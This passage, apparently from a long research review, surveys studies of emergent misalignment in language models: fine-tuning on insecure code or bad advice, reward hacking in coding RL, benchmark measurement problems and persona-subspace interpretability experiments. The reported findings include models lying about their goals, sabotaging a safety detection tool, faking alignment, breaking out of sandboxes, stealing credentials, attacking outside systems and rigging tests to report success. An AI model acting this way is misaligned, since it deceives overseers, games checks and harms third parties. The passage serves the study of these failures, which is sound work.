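| Insecure code | not given | 48% |

The subject of the training data mattered little in GPT-4.1 but considerably in Qwen. The proportion of bad examples also matters. When researchers at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once at least 75% of the code was insecure or at least 25% of the medical advice was bad. A few careless programs in a dataset are therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment, although the margin is smaller for medical advice.

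Emergent misalignment may not require harmful training data. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which training on unusual aesthetic preferences or scatological answers also caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict what training on narrowly harmful data would do.

### Cheating in Anthropic's coding environments

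A developer can avoid most of these datasets by checking the example answers. Reinforcement learning has no example answers to check, and the model may find a way to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts a list might write one that exits with a success code before the tests run.

Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using real coding environments from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Anthropic's researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about a few hacks, either in the prompt or by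 training it on synthetic documents such as articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked, and tested it in unrelated situations.

The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When one user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then composed what it called a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

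The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard kind of safety training in which people's preferences determine the score. Afterwards the model appeared aligned in conversation, the setting the safety training resembled, but remained misaligned on programming tasks. A developer who tested it only with chat questions would have concluded that the training had worked. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable was more effective. This fits the result of the educational control, where permission also removed most of the wider misalignment.

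In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. It did so even after noting that a target appeared to be real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy the grader that scored its answers. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

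Yet the same model appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misbehaviour reached many subjects, from computer security to biology, but seems to have been aimed only at a high score on the task at hand. By contrast, the model trained on insecure code gets no reward for telling a bored user to take old pills. "Emergent misalignment" now covers both patterns, though they may have different causes.

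### Partial replications and a failure

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments exactly because they lack Claude's weights and training environments. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version with two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). They used competitive programming problems with three built-in hacks. One hack defines an object whose equality check always returns true, so it passes any test that compares it with the right answer.

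In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks and left the hacks out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

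Cheating led to misalignment on some tests and hardly any on others. One run of the smaller Olmo model, which had read the documents, gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague. The same model gave them 4% of the time on a test of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, 5.5% on questions about alignment and 2.5% on questions from Betley and colleagues. A second run that differed only in its random seed gave misaligned responses 39% of the time on Frame Colleague. Part of the increase may not come from cheating, because a comparison model that had the same training without any working hacks also drifted towards misalignment.

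In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had found no such increase. Some of the effect in the open models may therefore come from the documents about cheating rather than from learning to cheat.

In a June 2026 experiment, researchers dropped the documents and hints and trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, by reinforcement learning alone on a wider range of hackable coding tasks. Both models discovered hacks by themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated more in some unfamiliar environments. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

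Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad example answers, so they are not simply resistant, and the difference must lie in the training. The models may have learned a collection of tricks without learning anything more general about cheating, or the documents in the earlier experiments may have taught models to associate the tricks with a dishonest character. Golechha and colleagues add that Claude may associate cheating with wrongdoing more strongly than open models do. No experiment has yet established which of these explains why reward hacking causes broad misalignment in some cases but not others.

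### What a misalignment rate measures

Ranking these experiments by their rates makes little sense because the rates depend heavily on the test. The smaller Olmo model's results range from 2.5% to 65% across tests, and GPT-4o's fall from 20% to about 6% when the questions change. A referee of the *Nature* paper noted that all the other models then in the paper had rates of around 3% or less on the 48 pre-registered questions. Betley responded with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact figure matters less than the existence of the effect. That is a fair defence of the discovery, but it is less helpful for judging whether one dataset is more dangerous than another.

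Golechha and colleagues give the Olmo run with the 65% result an overall score of 12.8%. This is the sum of its four rates divided by six, which appears to count two dropped tests as zeros. The mean of the four tests is about 19%, and most of that comes from one test, Frame Colleague.

Judges can also mistake confused answers for malicious ones. Golechha and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Anthropic's original judges had counted gibberish, evasions and misread questions as misalignment. An open model that replied "I do not have goals" could fail a test about its goals. One helpful answer about safety scored 17 out of 100 because it mentioned firearms. The opposite error occurred in a test that used a simple cipher, where most open models scored 0% because they could not decode the message. The researchers dropped the goals and cipher tests and gave the rest to a stricter judge,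 which flags an answer only if it shows clear ill intent. This judge raises fewer false alarms but may miss careless or subtle harm.

Even well-designed tests may miss the situation where a model misbehaves. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the follow-up study of reward hacking, said that ordinary alignment evaluations show little sign that the study's model is misaligned. After real cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

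### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

The 2026 benchmark by Domingues and colleagues addresses several of these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fine-tuned model, the researchers remove items on the same subject as its training data, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, gets no questions about malware.

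One study fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 combinations. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained models on a control version with the same prompts but good answers. These controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. The increases in misalignment after training on the original datasets therefore come from the bad answers, not from the subject of the training data or provocative test questions.

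The score for each behaviour is the share of the available room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the score is 0.17 / 0.40, or 0.425. The same score would mean an increase of 42.5 percentage points for a behaviour that started at zero. The deception rate in these models started between 46% and 70%, so the high deception scores correspond to smaller increases than they might suggest.

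These are the averages over the 13 datasets, with three of the eight behaviours shown separately:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
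| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Model size does not explain the order, which weakens the claim that the effect grows with scale, at least across model families. Ministral, the most affected model, also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The least affected, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the low-rank adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The researchers trained each combination only once, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

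Training on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average score of 0.00 across these models on the original eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the new benchmark. Training on wrong mathematics answers also produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions, but it raised deception on the new benchmark by 0.31.

The old rate on the eight questions is still a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed overall. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight behaviours is 0.84. It is much worse at showing which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

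These differences also constrain explanations of emergent misalignment. Many models with the same overall change misbehave in different ways, so either more than one mechanism for bad behaviour is involved, or the same mechanism has different effects in different models.

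## The evidence that fine-tuning recruits an existing persona mechanism

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning changes a representation the model already has of what kind of character is speaking. On this account, training on insecure code shifts the representation towards a careless or malicious character. Because the model uses the same representation whatever the subject, the shift also changes its answers about medicine, marriage and AI.

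### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a broad version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, and say many others had discussed it before. To predict text by all kinds of people and fictional characters, a model has to learn to simulate them during pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah call these simulated characters personas. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it.

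Under the persona selection model, training on an answer y to a prompt x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who hides security holes in code is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than someone who writes the same code for a class on security. This account therefore predicts the result of Betley and colleagues' educational control. It also covers the case of a model trained to use archaic bird names, which then stated that the United States has 38 states. The training had apparently made the Assistant more like someone from the 19th century.

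Marks and colleagues expect this kind of reuse partly because of an analogy with evolution, which adapted the forelimb bones of early vertebrates to many purposes. The analogy makes reuse plausible but is not evidence that it happened in any particular fine-tuning run. They also cite more direct evidence. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work after the model has become an assistant. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that represents how Assistant-like a chat model's character is, and the same direction exists in the pretrained model. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas can explain.

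The rule is often hard to apply before an experiment. Insecure code, for example, could come from a malicious character, a sarcastic one or an incompetent one, and each would behave differently on other tasks. A stronger test requires finding the representation inside the model and changing it.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the first detailed attempt to find such a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in several fields, and measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They used steering to find the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment among the 1,000 whose activity rose most.

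The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though those models still scored zero for misalignment. Several of the other features represent sarcasm.

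Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such a persona because the persona makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, and that its other habits become stronger too. Consistent with this, some reasoning models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for bad answers. A score carries much less information than an example answer, so broad misalignment from scores alone suggests that the training built on something already in the model.

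Chen and colleagues found similar evidence with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along one of these vectors and how strongly the model then shows that vector's trait.

However, the method is biased towards existing mechanisms, because a dictionary learned from pretraining data can represent a change only as an increase or decrease in the features it contains. It could therefore miss a mechanism that fine-tuning had created. No single persona explained the results either. The toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature for satire led to factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any one feature. Similarly, in a later benchmark by Domingues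 and colleagues, models with the same overall misalignment rate misbehaved in different ways.

### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues had to compare models before and after fine-tuning to find their features. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) first extracted the representation from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model with no harmful fine-tuning, and then tested it.

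Nadaf had the model answer questions under a neutral instruction, then ran each answer back through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as a writer of dangerously reckless guidance and once after a prompt describing a cautious writer. The answer's words were the same both times, so any difference in activations over them came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code). For each subject, the four directions that captured most of the difference formed the persona subspace.

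To compare two subjects, let U and V be tables whose four columns are the directions for each subject. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to the others in the same table. The overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / 4

which is the sum of the squares of all 16 dot products between the two sets, divided by four. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513. Two random subspaces of this size in the model's 5,120-dimensional space would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times what chance would produce.

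That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because chance overlap in so many dimensions is tiny. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, and for topic. The style subspaces had an average overlap of 0.801 across subjects, and the topic subspaces had an average of 0.455. Both are also at least hundreds of times the chance level.

A more useful test is whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace. Nadaf combined the four subjects' directions into three eight-dimensional cores, one each for persona, style and topic. The persona core's overlap was 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, both below the 0.30 limit Nadaf set in advance. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core. The overlap with style is still far above chance, presumably because reckless people also write somewhat differently.

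### The first step of fine-tuning

Nadaf next measured whether fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the model towards misaligned answers from the very first step. Each item in this test consists of a question unrelated to code, a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin is

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The first step of the optimiser, Adam, moves every parameter by almost exactly the same amount, up or down, whichever reduces the loss L on the training examples. The direction of this step is u = −sign(∇L), and the dot product ∇M · u is the rate at which the step raises the margin M. This is the gradient formula for side effects, corrected for the way Adam rescales each parameter's step.

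The first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. This held for 69% of the 75 groups of test questions, so the implied intent of the examples seems to matter from the start. But the difference was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared.

Harmless data produced this common push too. The cosine similarity between the first step and the direction that raises the margin fastest was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat and 0.0316 for insecure code that no longer matched the requests. For a random direction, it was practically zero. Almost any fine-tuning on text therefore starts by making the misaligned answers relatively more probable, for reasons Nadaf could not identify. A developer could not use this measure to identify a harmful dataset without a closely matched harmless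 one for comparison.

The measurement did predict which questions would change. Over a full run of 375 steps, the margin rose most on the questions where the first step had predicted the largest rise, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and this pattern was present by step 20. The pattern also held for the educational code, so it mostly shows which questions have margins that move easily.

The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The effect of intent that GPT-4o had shown between these two datasets was absent from this Qwen model's answers, and perhaps reversed.

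### Removing and adding the subspace

For the main interventions, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it clearly misaligned. The first intervention removed the persona subspace during training. At three of the model's 48 layers, the activation h became

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are up to four persona directions for that layer. This happened at every word and every training step. Nadaf then switched the removal off before testing the model, so the test shows what the weights had learned without the subspace.

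| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | Same intervention with a random subspace or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Add the leading persona direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Remove the subspace from a fine-tuned model | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Stop the weights from changing along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% | not tested |

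Removing the subspace during fine-tuning eliminated broad misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions. The answers also became more coherent, so the low rate of misalignment does not come from a broken model. Misalignment stayed near zero after a second pass through the training data, and the method also worked when Nadaf used advice on extreme sports. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt, who did the same with two other sizes of model and also found less misalignment.

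Adding more of the leading direction to the original model made its answers misaligned more often. The share of misaligned answers was 0% at a strength of 10% of the typical size of the activations, 0.3% at 15%, 5.6% at 20%, 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%. At least 98% of answers were coherent over this range, but fewer than 5% were coherent at a strength of 50%.

Removing the subspace after the model had become misaligned was much less effective, eliminating 36% of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). The finished model may have other ways of producing misaligned answers, or removal during testing may be weaker than removal throughout training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

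Nadaf also tried to edit the misalignment out of the weights, and three attempts failed:

- One edit aimed to remove the model's standing tendency to misbehave while preserving its ability to write as a bad character on request. The ability declined more than the tendency did.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
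- The last removed the persona directions from the weights that write into the residual stream. Steering made misaligned answers more probable at the same strength as before the edit, and when Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what came back lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

All three edits used the same simple method to translate directions in the activations into directions in the weights. The resulting weight directions barely overlap with those that fine-tuning uses, which probably explains why the edits failed. A different translation might work. Nadaf identified a set of weight directions shared by three misaligned models, and preventing fine-tuning from using them reduced the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But this also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, and Nadaf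 did not test whether editing these directions after training would help.

Another experiment tested whether a fixed amount of bad advice does more damage when it covers more subjects. It should if the model treats bad answers as evidence about the speaker, since someone who gives bad advice on many subjects is probably not just ignorant of one. Spreading the same amount of data over four subjects raised the probability of the misaligned answers by more than the separate effects could explain. However, most of the rise also occurred with harmless data, and one of the two comparisons changed sign when Nadaf used the full margin instead of only the misaligned half. In the model's actual answers, the misalignment rate was 26.9% for four subjects and 15.4% on average for one, a difference that could be due to chance.

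### How far the subspace experiments can be trusted

Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model gave reckless financial advice on 90.2% of the relevant questions without the intervention and on none with it. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss. An intervention that prevented the model from learning anything from the bad examples would give the same result, because there would be no narrow behaviour to spread.

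A harmless task survived the same removal in full, but this does not settle the matter because Nadaf measured success on both tasks with the judge's alignment score. Anything that raises alignment everywhere will score as a total loss of the reckless task and perfect retention of the harmless one. Giving reckless financial advice may also be part of the same disposition as the broader misbehaviour, in which case no intervention on this subspace could separate them. None of Nadaf's experiments substantially reduced broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour. The experiments also do not show whether the subspace represents misaligned characters in particular or is needed to portray any character.

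The random subspace is also a weak control. Both subspaces have four dimensions, but four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of the model's activity, much less than the persona directions do. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might disrupt training. The most informative control would have removed other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions, but Nadaf did not run one. The injection experiment is less exposed to this problem because it used random and persona directions of equal strength, and the random direction produced no misalignment over the range where answers stayed coherent.

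All of this evidence comes from one model, which was already an aligned chat model when Nadaf extracted the subspace. The experiments therefore cannot show whether pretraining created the subspace or later alignment training built or sharpened it. The extracted directions also overlap considerably with the model's Assistant direction, which represents its Assistant character (cosine similarity 0.565). Removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the Assistant direction still prevented misalignment, so damage to that direction does not explain the result.

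### Where the personas come from

A study of another model makes an origin in pretraining more likely. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. A model at this stage does not reliably follow instructions to play a role, so they had it continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm in one variant and is harmless in another. The difference between the model's activations in the two cases gave them a vector for "evil". They derived vectors for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way.

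Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour hardly worked even at the end. The early vectors pointed in rather different directions from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3), but they still increased the same traits when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to the finished chat model. A direction that the model learned from stories about a third person can therefore change how the Assistant speaks. These vectors are for single traits in a smaller model, not Nadaf's subspace, but they show that pretraining can supply this kind of representation.

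Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to identify the texts behind such features. They fine-tuned four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, and trained other copies on good advice in the same fields. Training on bad advice led to misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the models trained on bad advice than in those trained on good advice. They selected about 30 for each model, mostly because their labels mentioned topics such as manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

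About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment when the researchers added them to an aligned model. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. In Qwen, the best feature reached only 16%, compared with 27% from fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from the same strongly shifted group almost never had any effect. They are a better control than a random direction because fine-tuning had changed them too.

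Subtracting features also reduced misalignment in some cases. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, most notable for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in models trained on all three kinds of advice. But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in the fine-tuned models, so those features can cause misalignment without being what fine-tuning used. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature also did not predict how much misalignment it could cause.

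Vetter and colleagues looked for the likely origins of the features by searching a million web documents for those that activated each feature most. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, sarcastic commentary and texts about getting around restrictions, often on blogs and fan pages. The documents come from a public collection because the companies have not released the models' training data. The match is also only a correlation, since a text can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

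Training on more of these texts did not reliably bring out the villainous personas that the model may have learned from them. The researchers selected documents for three features, wrote a user request to match each document, and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. After training on these pairs, no model gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, and many answers became incoherent. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these synthetic pairs raised the rate of misaligned answers to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. In Gemma 2, the rate reached 10.8% with pairs based on the Gemma 3 feature.

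The subject matter contributed to this result, since synthetic pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same settings. But villainous content was not enough by itself. The answers may also need to look like something the Assistant would say, or some other property of model-written text may matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant's role rather than creating a new one. Stories about villains would then teach the model about villains without implying that the Assistant is one. The experiment fits this idea, but the incoherent answers show that the web texts were also poor training examples for a chat model.

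### Reuse, recruitment or repurposing

The recruitment of an existing mechanism fits these results best. Nadaf found the persona subspace in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, and adding its leading direction to that original model produced misaligned answers. The toxic persona in GPT-4o and about 25 features in Vetter and colleagues' four models had the same kind of effect. The backtracking direction in Llama, by contrast, had no visible effect before further training. There is also good evidence that fine-tuning makes the features in GPT-4o more active.

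Recruitment also requires the direction to have the same effect before and after fine-tuning, and the evidence for that is less complete. All three groups of experiments pushed the original model towards misalignment and the fine-tuned model away from it. Adding the same direction at the same strengths to both models would show whether fine-tuning had also changed the direction's effect.

The persona subspaces for medicine, finance, sport and code have a good deal in common, which is also some evidence of reuse. But Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities after removing the subspace, so it is unclear whether the damage is specific to behaviour that depends on character.

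Repurposing may have happened before the narrow fine-tuning, when the model was trained as an assistant. That training may have given a representation learned from fictional villains a new effect by connecting it to the Assistant's own answers. Steering can make an aligned chat model speak like a villain before it has seen any bad advice, so the persona features could already influence the Assistant's words. Bad advice would then only have to make them active by default. The suggestion that bad advice attaches an old persona to the Assistant's role would instead place the repurposing in the narrow fine-tuning.

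Harmful fine-tuning probably does more than recruit an existing persona mechanism. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The three other model families they tested also gave more extreme answers, and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role.

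The misaligned models did not answer like the original models playing an evil character, as they should have if training had simply selected one. Toxic characters played by the original models rated care and fairness low, whereas the misaligned models still rated both highly. In a large Qwen model, the representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, but the difference from training on secure code was clear only in the last few layers. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards a darker character and a loss of distinctions between characters can happen together. Much of the inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

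The internal evidence is contested too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the changes in a model's representations oscillated during training regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and argues that there is little evidence of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. This is a reason to doubt measurements of the direction in which training shifts a model's representations, but it does not explain why adding a persona direction to a model that has not been fine-tuned causes misaligned answers.

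Even if fine-tuning recruits existing personas, a developer can't predict its side effects by steering the original model without knowing which personas the training data will recruit. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment in response to the same question: a declaration of world domination, a lecture on the proper roles of men and women, and a call for mass mobilisation. Steering shows what each persona would do, but neither a feature's label nor how much fine-tuning strengthens it has reliably shown which persona will dominate.

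## Other explanations of broad change after narrow training

Fine-tuning on bad advice probably uses a persona mechanism the model already has, but several other explanations of emergent misalignment need no such mechanism or give it a smaller role. Harmful answers might spread to questions that resemble the training data. Fine-tuning might damage the model or undo its safety training. A broad change might also be the easiest way to fit the examples.

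### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that a developer can predict before training where it will appear. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and the usual data on insecure code, medicine, finance and sport. Their test questions were 822 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They kept only prompts that a model told to be evil had answered harmfully.

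They ran each question through the original model and recorded the activation a at the end of the prompt. They did the same for the training prompts and averaged the results to get a centre c. The distance between a question and the training data is then

d = 1 − (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. After fine-tuning, the model answered the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

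The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the nearby questions were not simply more provocative.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates the method's precision. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between individual questions. They also report the result from the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, distance partly measures how open-ended a question is, since open-ended questions lie closer to the advice data and leave more room for a harmful answer.

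Distance also failed to predict the evil scores when the meaning of a question stayed the same. Adding random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions changed the scores by an average range of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model, but the correlation with distance was at most 0.12 in absolute value. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer can fit that direction only after fine-tuning the model and seeing how it behaves.

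Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unusual aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. In one example, a chat answer expressing "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" became a function that returns the same sentence. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions on average. The similarity explanation predicts this result because the test questions were ordinary chat, which is closer in format to advice than to code. The result also fits the earlier finding that models trained on insecure code misbehave more when they have to answer in code. A persona explanation would also have to assume that the same sentence implies a less malicious speaker when it appears inside a function.

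*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) suggests why similarity matters. The researchers measured how fine-tuning changed two Qwen models' activations on the training prompts and on unrelated prompts. From the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts, they could reconstruct the changes on unrelated prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. The reconstruction worked better for prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. This overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked in a middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for 3% in the middle layer.

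Zhang and colleagues also predicted alignment scores for individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation, which is probably a better guide to how well a developer could predict these scores than the correlation of −0.73 between group averages. However, they fitted the predictions to scores from already fine-tuned models.

Similarity cannot fully explain broad change because the distance depends only on the prompts, and the training answers determine how the model changes. Distance helps predict which questions the change will affect, but it would give the same prediction for a dataset of insecure code and for one that answers the same requests with secure code. Only the insecure code causes broad misalignment.

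### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If all emergent misalignment came from one persona mechanism, different training data should move a model in the same direction. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that it does. They took models trained on different kinds of bad advice and subtracted each model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers. According to Nadaf, the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction from one model reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Nadaf points out that all these models were fine-tuned versions of a single released model, so the result shows only that different datasets change that one model in similar ways.

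Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with training data in other formats:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |
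| Qwen | medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets look like ordinary conversation, even if one is about medicine and the other about music, but hardly similar when one dataset is insecure code.

The researchers then removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, so a developer who assumed that direction was universal would have made the model more misaligned.

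This evidence comes from a single removal in a single model. The directions may capture differences in style as well as harmfulness, for example if a code-trained model's misaligned answers contain more code than its aligned ones. That could make two directions look unrelated even if the models shared a mechanism. Style differences do not easily explain why removing the wrong direction made the model worse.

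Within advice data, the agreement extends to particular attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the top five for all three models. The researchers then gave each fine-tuned model the original model's outputs at its own top five heads:

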